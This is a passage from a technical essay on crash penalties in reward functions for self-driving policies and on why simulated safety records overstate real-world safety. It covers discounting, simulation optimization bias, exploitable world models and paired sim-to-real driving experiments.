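| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 0 | 1 | −0.75 if it stops there, 0.25 if it drives on and arrives | 1.25 trips if it stops there, none if it drives on |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 0 | 100 | 49 | none |

The table leaves out discounting and small rewards, such as those for staying in lane. "None" means the crash scores higher than staying parked. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cars can continue after a collision, so a car that hits something and then reaches its goal still gains reward overall. Converting the paper's 1.25 trips into kilometres would require a typical trip length.

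CaRL fails the test by the widest margin. Under its reward, a car that crashes after covering more than 1% of its route scores higher than a parked car, and on the one- to two-kilometre routes where Jaeger and colleagues tested it, 1% is 10 to 20 metres. Yet the trained policy had about a seventh as many vehicle collisions as Roach, an older policy with a more complicated reward, and far fewer pedestrian collisions. Gigaflow did even better, averaging more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. If its weights are anywhere near those of the two systems that imitate it, it crashed a million times less often than it could have while still outscoring a parked car.

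Crash rates in simulation can thus be very low even with a low penalty, probably because a skilled policy with accurate information rarely has to choose between safety and progress. On a real road, with worse information, it would have to choose more often, so the size of the penalty would matter more.

The crash rate also depends on how the other traffic drives. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compares a simple reward, for reaching goals and avoiding collisions and road departures, with one that adds comfort and lane-keeping. Both gave low collision rates when the policy drove among copies of itself, but neither did when the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead.

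A learned world model generates observations but no score, so policies that train inside one need a reward from another source. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a policy that learned in generated scenes, and XPeng also uses its world model for reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues report that developers commonly use a benchmark's score as the reward for policies that have already learned by imitation.

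Such a score can tightly limit how much worse a crash counts than a wasted trip, because it cannot fall below 0. The nuPlan benchmark, as Jaeger and colleagues describe it, averages progress, comfort and other qualities on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets the score to 0 after a collision. Applying the test requires knowing what a parked car scores. If it scores 0, any chance of finishing is better than staying parked. If it scores 50 and a perfect drive scores 100, the indifference point is one crash per successful drive, or about one every 300 metres for a 15-second scene at 50 kilometres per hour. For the indifference point to be one crash per million kilometres, the parked car would have to score about 99.99998.

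### What discounting does to a penalty

These calculations count every reward in full, but training algorithms usually discount later ones. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 5 seconds away keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of its weight, and a crash 30 seconds away keeps 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. The table compares this example with three of the policies above and with another from the survey, which learned to drive through a roundabout.

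| Policy | Discount factor | Step | Weight of a crash 5 s away | 30 s away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 61% | 5% |
| CIRL | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| Roundabout policy | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 88% | 47% |
| Rowe and colleagues | 0.999 | 0.3 s | 98% | 90% |
| LeTS-Drive | 1 | 0.1 s | 100% | 100% |

Discounting shrinks future progress as well as future crashes. If a car faces the same small risk in every second of a drive, both shrink equally and the indifference point does not move. It moves when the reward comes before the danger. Suppose the road is flooded halfway through the 10-kilometre trip. At 60 kilometres per hour, the crash is 3,000 steps away when the car sets off. At a factor of 0.99, even a penalty of 10 million then weighs less than a millionth of a point, so it has no influence on whether the car takes that road.

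Discounting also lowers the value of waiting. Jaeger and colleagues rely on this, as their reward has no separate term for arriving sooner. The effect can be large. If a car earns 1 point per step, its discounted future is worth 100 points at a factor of 0.99, and waiting 5 seconds for a gap in traffic reduces that to about 60. If pulling out at once carries a crash risk q, and a crash subtracts 100 points and ends the drive, pulling out is worth 100 − 200q. The car does better by going whenever q is below about 20%. With a penalty of 10 million points, the limit falls to about four in a million.

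### When a crash ends the drive

When a crash ends a drive, the car also loses the rewards it could still have earned, which acts as a second penalty. In CaRL, these lost rewards are most of the deterrent. A car that crashes after 40% of the route loses 61 points, the 60 still to come plus the penalty of 1. The same crash at 99% of the route loses it only 2 points, although the harm to a person it hits is the same.

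Discounting limits how large this second penalty can get. At a steady 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, future rewards add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points, the same as 100 undiscounted steps. At ten steps a second, that is 10 seconds of driving, or about 140 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. If a developer only ended the drive after a crash and added no separate penalty, the crash would count as a loss of about 140 metres of progress, however long the trip was.

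A crash in the last second of a training drive can still incur this second penalty. When time runs out, Sisask and colleagues add the network's estimate of what the car would have earned had the drive continued, so a late crash still forfeits that amount. They end the drive after a crash only for cars whose collision coefficient is at least 0.5. Rowe and colleagues instead leave the crashed car in the road, where it becomes an obstacle for other cars.

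When the rewards still to come are negative, a crash that ends the drive becomes more attractive because the policy avoids them. The roundabout policy lost 1 point for every second it stood still and 10 points for a collision, plus 1 for leaving the lane. If an obstacle blocked the way for more than 11 seconds, crashing into it scored better than waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues warn of the same problem.

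Jaeger and colleagues had the opposite problem in nuPlan, where each drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. A car that had finished had no more reward to lose by crashing, so they added a small reward for every moment without a serious infraction. A parked car can also collect this reward, so the indifference point depends on the reward's size.

### Large penalties and cars that refuse to move

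The main objection to large penalties is that they prevent learning. Suppose an untrained policy earns 10 points per kilometre and crashes every 100 metres. It earns 1 point between crashes, so with a penalty of 10 million, the quickest way to improve its score is to stop moving. Stopping is the right choice for a car that drives this badly, but a car that never moves gets no practice. Jaeger and colleagues keep their penalty at 1 to avoid punishing the policy for starting to drive.

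Policies do get stuck like this, though the clearest published case doesn't involve a large crash penalty. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy with Roach's reward, which rewards the right position, direction and speed. When they quadrupled the amount of experience in each learning update, the policy stood still on many routes, still receiving the rewards for position and direction, and its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. In other runs, the policy sometimes waited at green lights because it received a reward for standing at the next red one.

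Jaeger and colleagues also discuss an earlier reward that penalizes collisions and leaving the road but gives nothing for progress. If other cars react, never moving is the best policy under that reward, however small the penalties are. A policy can therefore learn to stay still because of the rest of the reward, and lowering the crash penalty may not fix this.

The second part of the objection, that large penalties make learning unstable, is stronger. A policy that already meets the target of one crash per million kilometres crashes once in 100,000 trips of 10 kilometres, so a penalty of 10 million points lowers its score by an average of 100 points per trip. But nearly every trip incurs no penalty and a very few incur the full 10 million, so the standard deviation is about 31,600 points. Estimating the average with a standard error of 10 points takes ten million trips, or 100 million kilometres.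 Gigaflow's simulator covers 7.2 million kilometres an hour, so a single estimate would take about 14 hours of a training run that lasts less than ten days.

An update that uses less data will usually contain no crash, but occasionally one crash will outweigh everything else in it. Rowe and colleagues, like many developers, cap the size of each update. The cap protects the network, but it may also mean that a penalty of 10 million changes the policy little more than one of 10,000.

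Knox and colleagues reply that the developer can start with a small penalty and raise it in stages as the policy improves, until it reaches its true value. The indifference point shows how fast the penalty can rise. For driving to stay worthwhile at 10 points per kilometre, the penalty has to remain below ten times the number of kilometres that the policy currently drives per crash. A policy that manages 1 kilometre can take a penalty of just under 10. At 1,000 kilometres the limit is 10,000, and at a million it is 10 million. The developer can also skip the first stages by starting with a policy that has learned from human drivers. (In a CMDP, the Lagrange multiplier makes a similar adjustment automatically.)

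This is a good way to get learning started, but it does much less about instability, because the last stages combine the largest penalties with the rarest crashes. Knox and colleagues left it to future work to show that a policy can learn under an acceptably strict reward function. Self-play with random weights provides some indirect evidence that it can, since the reckless settings give the network plenty of driving experience while the cautious ones teach it to avoid crashes. The policies of Sisask and colleagues and of Rowe and colleagues do drive at their strictest settings, but those settings still accept a crash about every kilometre, and these results don't show whether a policy could learn under a penalty thousands of times larger.

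Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for near misses, for instance when the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction) becomes short. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the policy has more to learn from. However, the car may learn to keep its distance even where passing close by is safe.

Staging can also stall. If a policy stops improving at 10,000 kilometres per crash, any penalty above 100,000 makes staying parked the best choice. Whether the car should stay parked depends on what a crash costs. If travel is worth $1 per kilometre and the average collision does $20,000 of harm, the car does twice as much harm as good and should stay parked. If the average harm is $5,000, the car is worth driving, and a penalty that keeps it parked is too high.

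## Why a policy chosen in simulation looks safer than it is

A developer who has set the right penalty for every crash still needs to know how often a policy crashes. Developers usually train many versions of a policy, test each one in simulation and keep the one with the best record. That record tends to make the policy look safer than it is, even when the simulator is right on average.

Suppose 20 policies each have a true crash rate of 1% per scenario, and a developer tests each of them on 100 scenarios, with independent results. Each policy has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of finishing without a crash, so about seven of the 20 will have a clean record. The chance that none of them does is about one in 10,000. The developer may conclude that a policy with no crashes is safer than the rest, although all 20 are equally dangerous. The average measured crash rate across all 20 will be close to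 the correct 1%, but the rate for the policy with the best record will almost certainly be too low.

### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimization bias. Write R(π) for the true average score of a policy π, and R̂(π) for the score it happens to get in one round of tests. Assume that the errors are unbiased, so that R̂(π) averages out to R(π) over many rounds. The bias is then

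E[max R̂(π)] − max R(π) ≥ 0

where E is the average over many rounds and max picks the highest score among all the policies.

On average, the winner's simulated score can't be lower than its true score. Let π* be the truly best policy. It competes in every round, so the highest simulated score is always at least as high as the score of π*. Over many rounds, the simulated score of π* averages its true score, R(π*), so the highest score averages at least R(π*). No policy, including the winner, has a true score above R(π*). The winner's simulated score is therefore higher on average than its true score, unless π* comes top in every round.

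For a cost, lower is better and the inequality turns around:

E[min Ĉ(π)] ≤ min C(π)

The lowest simulated crash rate among the candidate policies is on average no higher than their lowest true crash rate, and usually it is lower. A limit on the crash rate doesn't prevent this. If the limit is 2% and the test has 100 scenarios, a policy that truly crashes in 3% of scenarios has a 42% chance of passing. If it drives faster than the policies truly within the limit, it will also beat them on reward.

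Testing each policy on more scenarios reduces the bias. With 1,000 scenarios per policy, a clean record is very unlikely, but the best of the 20 would still have between four and five crashes on average, compared with ten for a typical policy. The bias also shrinks if the developer tests all the policies on the same scenarios and they tend to fail in the same ones. If those scenarios happen to be easy, all 20 policies may have clean records. Those records would still make the policies look too safe, but choosing among them would not add to the error.

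Choosing a policy by its simulated score is still worthwhile. Suppose that ten of the policies crash in 0.5% of scenarios and the other ten in 2%. A policy that doesn't crash in 100 scenarios then has about an 82% chance of being one of the safer ten. The true crash rate of such a policy is about 0.8% on average, which is higher than the zero observed in simulation but lower than the 1.25% average for a policy picked at random.

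A policy's safety record in simulation can look too good because of luck, but also because the simulator has errors that the policy learns to exploit, replays traffic that doesn't react to the car, or leaves out rare situations.

### Errors that a policy learns to exploit

Repeating a simulated test averages out luck but not systematic errors in the simulator. If simulated tyres grip too well on wet roads, every policy that takes wet bends fast gets too high a score every time it is tested, and training shifts towards those policies. Muratore and colleagues point out that any method that searches for higher scores will find the ones that come from modelling errors.

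*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves how hard this is to rule out. It defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies the opposite way to reality. When policies can vary continuously, as neural networks can, any simulator whose ranking differs from the real one at all must get some pair backwards. (The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and leaves out trivial cases in which every policy scores the same.)

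The two policies might differ by a negligible amount, so the paper also works out how accurate a simulator must be to prevent larger reversals. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. To guarantee that no policy beats another by more than 1 point in simulation but loses to it by more than 1 point in reality, the developer needs a simulator whose probabilities for what happens next are off by no more than about one in 10,000 for every state and action. This is a worst-case requirement, and a much cruder simulator may still correctly rank the policies that matter.

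Learned world models underpredict crashes because the people in recorded drives nearly always avoided them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings that end in a collision involving the recording car. Each model received the camera image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. The researchers watched the generated videos and found a collision in 9% of the scenes for Vista and 12% for GEM. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, either the car left the path it was supposed to follow, often by slowing or stopping, or the two vehicles kept pace so that the gap never closed. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished, which *StressDream* (2026) also observed in a world model trained without collision data. A new model trained on real accident videos as well as ordinary driving produced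 the collision in 86% of the scenes.

The researchers then tested whether the error changes decisions. They drove a van at low speed on a closed route in Wisconsin while a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart crossed in front of it. For 30 moments when the dummy had started to enter the van's path, a program generated video of the van braking and of it driving on, scored both and chose the action with the higher score. It chose to brake in only 30% of cases with Vista, and in all of them with the new model. The 30 moments come from six trials, so they are far from independent, and the program chose between two ready-made paths. But a policy trained inside Vista would get its rewards from the same kind of generated video.

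A world model that misses few dangerous actions can still be risky if the car has many actions to choose from. The world model in *Jev with Foresight* (2026), which predicts the time to collision, missed 7.9% of the dangerous actions in replayed traffic. If a car had ten dangerous options and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one looked safe would be 56%. Similar actions are probably missed together, which would lower that chance.

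Generated motion can also fail to reflect physical conditions. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) studied a world model of a simulated two-legged walker. When they made the floor very slippery, the walker's score fell from about 650 to about 200, but their measure of how the generated motion unfolds hardly changed. A driving world model with this fault might generate dry-road braking distances on ice. However, the study tested a walker, not a car, and the model received only five frames before continuing the motion, which may have been too few to reveal the slippery floor.

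Researchers have done more to guard against rendering artifacts in scenes that software reconstructs from recorded drives than to measure how those artifacts affect policies. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) trained two camera-based policies in such scenes. They froze the part of each network that processes images, so that it would not adapt to the artifacts, and trained only the part that plans the path. They did not report what happens without the freeze.

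There is little direct evidence that driving policies exploit these simulators. None of these projects trained a policy in a flawed world model and then counted its crashes on a road. XPeng says its road testers noticed improvements in the policy it trained with its world model, but it has published no figures from road tests. Yang and colleagues list limited testing on real vehicles among the field's open problems.

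### Traffic that does not react

Recorded traffic repeats the movements from real drives, almost all of which ended safely. A replayed car may give way even if the policy never signalled, so the policy can learn to rely on gaps that a real driver might close. *SAFER* (2026) objects to training methods that assume the world doesn't react to the car, because they leave out the interactions that safety depends on.

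Rules that correct for replay can miss other dangers. In the AlpaSim tests that Da Col and colleagues ran, only front and side impacts counted as the policy's fault, since a replayed car behind it can't brake. This is fair to a policy that stops for a good reason, but it also exempts one that brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind. The collision count therefore misses behavior that would be dangerous on a busy road.

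Letting the other vehicles react, as *PerlAD* (2026) does with a learned model of their behaviour, replaces one source of error with another, because simulated drivers may be too predictable. *Jev with Foresight* found recorded drivers less predictable than simulated ones, so it subtracted one second from its predicted time to collision.

### Situations that never come up

A simulated record can also look too good when only one policy is tested and the simulator is accurate. Suppose a policy always crashes in a situation that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, and never crashes otherwise. A random sample of 1,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of missing that situation and showing no crashes. If the situation comes up once, the measured crash rate is 0.1%, ten times the true rate. The measured rate is correct on average, but nine out of ten developers running this test will get a rate that is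 too low. If the scenario library doesn't contain the situation, every developer will measure a crash rate of zero.

The situation missing from a test is sometimes as ordinary as a fast road. VaVAM, one of the two policies that Da Col and colleagues trained, was first trained to plan on datasets in which fewer than 1% of scenes exceed 50 kilometres per hour, compared with 22% of their reconstructed scenes. VaVAM doesn't receive its own speed as an input, and on fast roads it planned paths that were too slow. The simulated controller turned the implied braking into swerves, and the car left the road. A test on scenes like those in the first datasets would hardly have exposed the problem.

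Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, added 17 kinds of scenario to CARLA. They built 100 pairs of routes, each pairing a standard CARLA situation with a version that changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The success rate of seven learned policies was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the standard ones. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, but its score fell by about 70% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that it had learned the sizes and positions of CARLA's usual obstacles too exactly. *LaWanle* (2026) left CARLA out of its tests for a similar reason, arguing that its game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

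Some of the new scenarios are bizarre. The four strongest policies all failed completely when a wall blocked the road, though in four of the five cases the wall carried a full-size picture of a road. A rule-based program that also receives the true positions lost only 1.8%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios, so its result mainly shows that the scenarios can be solved.

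### Fresh scenarios, second simulators and random settings

The simplest remedy for a lucky record is to test the chosen policy again on scenarios that played no part in the choice. In the example with 20 policies, the winner would crash once in 100 new scenarios on average, which is its true rate. It still has a 37% chance of another clean record, so the result is noisy, but it is no longer biased in the policy's favour. The new scenarios can be used this way only once. If the developer rejects a policy that crashes and tries the next one with a clean first record, it takes fewer than three attempts on average to find one that passes both tests, and that policy still crashes in 1% of scenarios.

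Da Col and colleagues tested their two policies on 441 public scenes held out of training, then submitted the policies to a challenge with private scenes. The scores below are out of 100.

| Policy | Public scenes | Private scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 before training in AlpaSim | 26.5 | 25.1 |
| LTFv6 after | 41.8 | 32.2 |
| VaVAM before training in AlpaSim | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| VaVAM after | 37.1 | 35.8 |

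On the private scenes, VaVAM kept most of its improvement, but LTFv6's shrank from 15.3 points to 7.1. Choices that happened to suit the public scenes may account for some of this. The private scenes may also have been harder in ways that affected the trained policy more than the original one, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

An error built into the simulator remains even when the test scenarios are new. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* trained a policy in scenes that its world model generated, then tested it in the same world model on 1,000 separate test scenes. The policy collided in 0.4% of them, compared with 1.2% and 1.4% for two policies without this training. If the world model sometimes makes a hazard vanish, it would do so in both training and testing. Xiaomi added artificial crash videos to the world model's training data, which should help, but the test doesn't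 measure how many collisions the world model still fails to simulate.

Testing in a second simulator can expose errors that the two simulators don't share. The policy in *Lao Siji* scored 0.907 out of 1 in AlpaSim, compared with 0.774 for a policy that the challenge's organisers had also trained there. In HUGSIM, another simulator that reconstructs real scenes, the two policies scored 0.460 and 0.457, too close to tell apart. Luck may have added to the AlpaSim lead, because the researchers chose their training recipe and final version on the same scenes. But it can't explain much of the 0.133 difference. Scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of only 0.009, so the best of 34 runs would typically beat the average by about 0.02.

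Most of the lead came from a rule that slows the car behind another vehicle. That is reasonable driving, and the rule may matter more in AlpaSim's scenes and under its scoring. The more important result also held in the second simulator, HUGSIM, where training in AlpaSim raised openpilot's score from 0.182 to 0.460. But both simulators build their scenes from recorded drives, so an error common to such reconstructions could go undetected in both.

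Domain randomization changes the training itself by varying the simulated conditions. Suppose roads are equally often dry and wet. A brisk policy scores 10 on dry roads and 0 on wet ones, for an average of 5, and a cautious policy scores 6 on both. If the developer draws one simulator at random, the brisk policy wins with 10 when the roads are dry, and the cautious policy wins with 6 when they are wet. The winning score averages 8, although neither policy truly averages more than 6. With two simulators drawn independently, the brisk policy wins only if both have dry roads, and the winning score averages 7.

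Muratore and colleagues prove that the average winning score never rises as the developer adds more simulators. Their algorithm estimates how far a policy may fall short of the best one, and stops training when the estimate is small enough. Policies it trained only in simulation could balance a real ball on a plate and a real pendulum on a cart, which are much simpler tasks than driving.

Their proof also measures the bias against the average over all the randomized simulators, which is the right comparison only if the real world lies within the range of settings. Varying the grip from 0.9 to 1.1 times its usual value doesn't prepare a policy for ice, and changing the grip doesn't restore a van that the world model has deleted. In the walker study, Schäfer and colleagues trained with random friction, but the generated motion still didn't respond to friction. Some developers train for the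 worst sampled simulator instead of the average, but this also covers only errors that the samples contain.

### When simulation overstates the danger

The bias can reverse if simulated road users are more aggressive than real ones, or less able to avoid a crash. In the earlier example, 20 policies each truly crash in 1% of scenarios. If aggressive simulated traffic raises that rate to 2%, there is still a 94% chance that at least one policy has a clean record over 100 scenarios, so the chosen policy will probably still look safer than it is. If the simulated rate is 5%, the best record has about 1.4 crashes on average, which makes that policy look slightly more dangerous than it is. Testing it on fresh scenarios would then make the estimate worse, because the expected crash rate would be 5%, further from the true 1%.

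Replayed traffic can cause false alarms because it doesn't react to the policy's car. *Lao Siji* describes cars that stopped on time but set off again later than the human driver had, and were hit from behind by a replayed car. Its policy also had 44 front collisions that counted as its own fault over three training runs. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of these, and in 31 the policy was ahead of the human, typically by about two seconds. Some real drivers would have braked for it, but others might not have, and pulling out two seconds early may well be reckless, so it isn't clear how many of these collisions are false alarms.

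Adding crashes to a world model's training data can also make the model predict crashes too often. The new model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* generated a collision in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the dashcam collection it had trained on, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset, no model exceeded 1%. But real crashes are much rarer than that. If one in 10,000 clips of ordinary driving ends in a crash, a 1% error rate produces about 100 false crashes for every real one.

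In the trials with the dummy, the new model made three mistakes, each time braking just before the dummy started to cross. Braking slightly early for a pedestrian does little harm. But a policy trained on 100 false crashes for every real one might brake for people who are only standing on the pavement, and a driver following close behind might not expect it.

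## Experiments that compare simulated with real driving

A simulated drive can mislead developers by giving false confidence, when the simulated car gets through a situation in which the real car fails, or a false alarm, when only the simulated car fails. To find out how often each occurs, they use paired runs, in which the same policy drives the same scenario in simulation and in reality.

The table gives invented results for 100 paired runs.

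| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passes | 90 | 4 |
| Simulated car fails | 4 | 2 |

Of 100 runs, six fail in simulation and six fail in reality, and the two results agree in 92. But the simulation missed four of the six real failures, and four of its own six failures were false alarms. A useless simulation in which the car always passed would agree with reality in 94 runs. Developers therefore need to know how many runs passed in both, failed in both, failed only in simulation, and failed only in reality. In their review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public benchmarks that report these four numbers and separate routine runs from those close to the line between passing and failing.

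Equal failure rates in simulation and on real roads can also have different causes. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the example of a vehicle that brakes hard for things that aren't there. In simulation it may falsely detect pedestrians in crowded scenes, while on a real highway it may falsely detect pieces of tyre. It could brake hard equally often in both, but fixing the simulated problem would not fix the real one.

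### Four kinds of measurement

Sensor data is the easiest thing to compare. Researchers take a real photograph and a simulated image of the same scene and compute a score such as structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. A low score means the driving policy may react differently to the two images, but the policy may also ignore whatever differs. A high score doesn't guarantee the same reaction, because a distant pedestrian missing from the simulated image hardly changes the score.

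To compare vehicle response, researchers send the same steering, throttle and brake commands to a real car and a simulated one. Errors in the simulation matter more when the car has less room to stop. If the real car needs 20 centimetres more than the simulated one, it still stops safely where the simulated car had two metres to spare, but it crashes where the simulated car had only 10 centimetres.

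Trajectory distance measures how far apart the simulated and real cars' paths are when the policy drives both, so it reflects errors in the sensors and the vehicle together. A common version is the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, from start to end, without either turning back. A one-metre deviation towards a wall counts the same as one away from it.

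Developers most need to know whether simulated and real tests agree on failures, but this is the hardest kind of agreement to measure because it requires real failures. Researchers often measure one of the other three kinds and hope that it predicts failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which an error in the simulator may change how the car drives, which may change whether it passes. Researchers need separate evidence for each link in this chain.

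Of the 235 studies in the review, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour such as paths and speeds, 37 compared vehicle response, and 34 measured safety outcomes, including 26 that measured collision rates. Only 61 studies used more than one of these four types of metric, and three used all four.

Researchers have worked more on reducing the gap between simulated and real driving than on measuring how much of it remains. About 76% of the studies proposed a way to reduce the gap, but 15 of these had no substantive evaluation. A method can be more accurate than an uncorrected simulator and still leave too much error.

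In 55 studies the reference for comparison was real throughout, from the road and the traffic to the sensors and the car's controls. Fifty of those included physical experiments, and the other five relied on recordings. Another 14 studies compared their simulation with a reference that was itself fully simulated. A study of camera images can reasonably use recordings, but a claim about closed-loop driving needs a real drive. (The review covers only peer-reviewed research, so it leaves out whatever developers publish on their own websites.)

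### A model car in four set-ups

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) took all four kinds of measurement on one vehicle. They laid out indoor tracks for a Donkey Car, an open-source model car with a camera and a depth sensor, and rebuilt the tracks in a simulator. Motion-capture cameras measured the real car's position to within a millimetre.

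The experiment tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system drives from camera images and learned by imitating 50 recorded laps of the real track. The modular system uses separate programs to find obstacles in the depth data, plan a path around them and steer along it.

Each system drove in reality, in pure simulation (software-in-the-loop) and in mixed reality, with virtual objects added to the real sensor data. Two of the three courses also had a vehicle-in-the-loop test, which used the real car with simulated sensor data. One course had two obstacles on straight stretches. A harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another immediately after it. The third was in an unfamiliar room with a busier background, narrower lane markings and a different floor colour.

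A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. On the first two courses, the researchers repeated the real drives until they had at least five runs and four successes, then did the same number of runs in the other set-ups. The table gives the number of failures.

| Course and system | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
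| Easier, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the simulation produced too few failures for the modular system and too many for the end-to-end system. The modular system hit an obstacle in two real runs and left the road in two more, but it never failed in simulation. The end-to-end system left the road in every simulated run but completed every real one.

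The end-to-end system still failed in every vehicle-in-the-loop run, which used a real car but simulated images. The modular system failed in two of these runs, but it hit a different obstacle and left the road in a different place than in reality. Mixed reality reproduced the real number of failures in all six rows. The modular system's collisions happened at the same spot as in reality, though it left the road at slightly different points.

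The sensor measurements fit these results. In scenes with obstacles, the simulated camera images had a structural similarity of 0.21 to the real ones, compared with 0.93 for the mixed-reality images. The depth data had an average error of 11 centimetres in simulation and 4 centimetres in mixed reality.

In the unfamiliar room, the end-to-end system drove worse in reality than in simulation, the reverse of its result on the harder course. It left the road in all three real runs, after covering 37% of the track on average, but had no trouble in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator hid the problem because its visuals did not change to match the new room. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the system drove well on simulated images here, when it had failed on the harder course because simulated images looked unlike its training images. The track's simpler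 shape may be part of the explanation.

For the same system, the simulated failure rate was too low in the unfamiliar room and too high on the harder course. Raising or lowering the rate for both would reduce one error but increase the other, so no single correction would work.

To find out why the modular system had failed, the researchers bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the true position of every obstacle. The system then had no failures in eight real runs or eight simulated ones, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The earlier failures therefore came from detecting obstacles too late in reality, a problem that didn't appear in simulation because the simulator's depth data was cleaner.

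### How strong this evidence is

With so few runs, some of these differences could be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if failure were equally likely in simulation and reality. On the harder course, the end-to-end system failed all five simulated runs and none of the five real ones. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten runs fail, and only two of them put all the failures in one setting. The probability is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008, so the false alarm is unlikely to have been luck.

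It is less certain that simulation gave false confidence. The modular system failed in four of 16 runs, and four failures can be distributed among 16 runs in 1,820 ways. All four are real in 70 of these and all four are simulated in another 70. If the set-up made no difference, the probability of such a one-sided split would therefore be 140/1,820, or about 0.08. For the end-to-end system in the unfamiliar room, it would be 2/20, or 0.10. The chance that all seven failures across the two cases would happen in reality is 1/26 × 1/20, or one in 520, but this overstates the evidence because the two cases were singled out after the results were known.

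On the harder course, the end-to-end system failed in all ten runs with simulated images (pure simulation and vehicle-in-the-loop) and in none of the ten with real or mixed images. This is very strong evidence that the images caused the false alarm. The modular system failed in two of 16 runs with simulated depth data and eight of 16 with real or mixed data. If the kind of data made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur with a probability of about 0.05.

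The test with perfect obstacle positions had zero failures in eight real runs, compared with four in eight earlier. This comparison has the same probability of 0.08 and uses the same four failures, so it adds less than it seems to. The paths also matched much more closely, which is separate evidence that perception was to blame.

These probabilities all assume that the runs are independent, but runs on the same course had the same bends and obstacles. If a simulator produces nearly the same drive every time, five failures in five runs are little more informative than one. The statistics can therefore show that simulation and reality differed on this track, but not how often they would differ on others.

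Counting only collisions would have missed most of the disagreement between simulated and real driving. The end-to-end system's failures were all lane departures, so it had no collisions in any set-up. The modular system had two collisions in eight real runs and none in simulation, but this could easily be luck (chance alone would produce a difference at least this large with probability about 0.47).

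The other measurements did not reliably predict failures either. On the harder course, the modular system's path was slightly further from the real path in vehicle-in-the-loop tests (1.49 metres) than in pure simulation (1.37 metres), although its number of failures was closer to the real number. The largest errors in vehicle response seem not to have mattered on this course. The simulated car turned left with a radius of about 1 metre, while the real car needed 1.8 metres, yet both cars avoided the obstacles every time once the planner knew where they were.

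### From a model car to the road

Tests with an indoor model car leave out much of what makes driving dangerous. This car averaged 0.6 metres per second in its throttle tests, slower than most people walk, and stopped within 18 centimetres. It carried no passengers whose weight could shift, it wasn't driven in rain, and its obstacles never moved. A workstation ran the driving software in every set-up, so the experiment didn't test delays from an onboard computer. Braking and steering errors could matter far more in a full-size car at speed.

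The simulator's graphics were also fairly crude, which Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge may have widened the gap. They expect full-size cars and industrial simulators to have similar problems, but to a different degree. Mixed reality may be harder to get right at road distances. The depth data misplaced a virtual obstacle by 3 centimetres when it was 40 centimetres away, and by 12 centimetres when it was 160 centimetres away.

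Unlike the policies in the previous sections, neither system learned to drive in the simulator. The end-to-end network had trained only on real images, which probably explains why it performed poorly on simulated ones. A policy trained in simulation has learned from the simulator's images and may also have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, so the greater danger is probably that simulated tests will overstate how well it drives on real roads.

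### Full-size vehicles

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to combine real and simulated outcomes at full scale. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators who could take over if a situation looked dangerous. When an operator takes over, no one can observe whether the software would have crashed, so the paper used simulation to estimate what would have happened.

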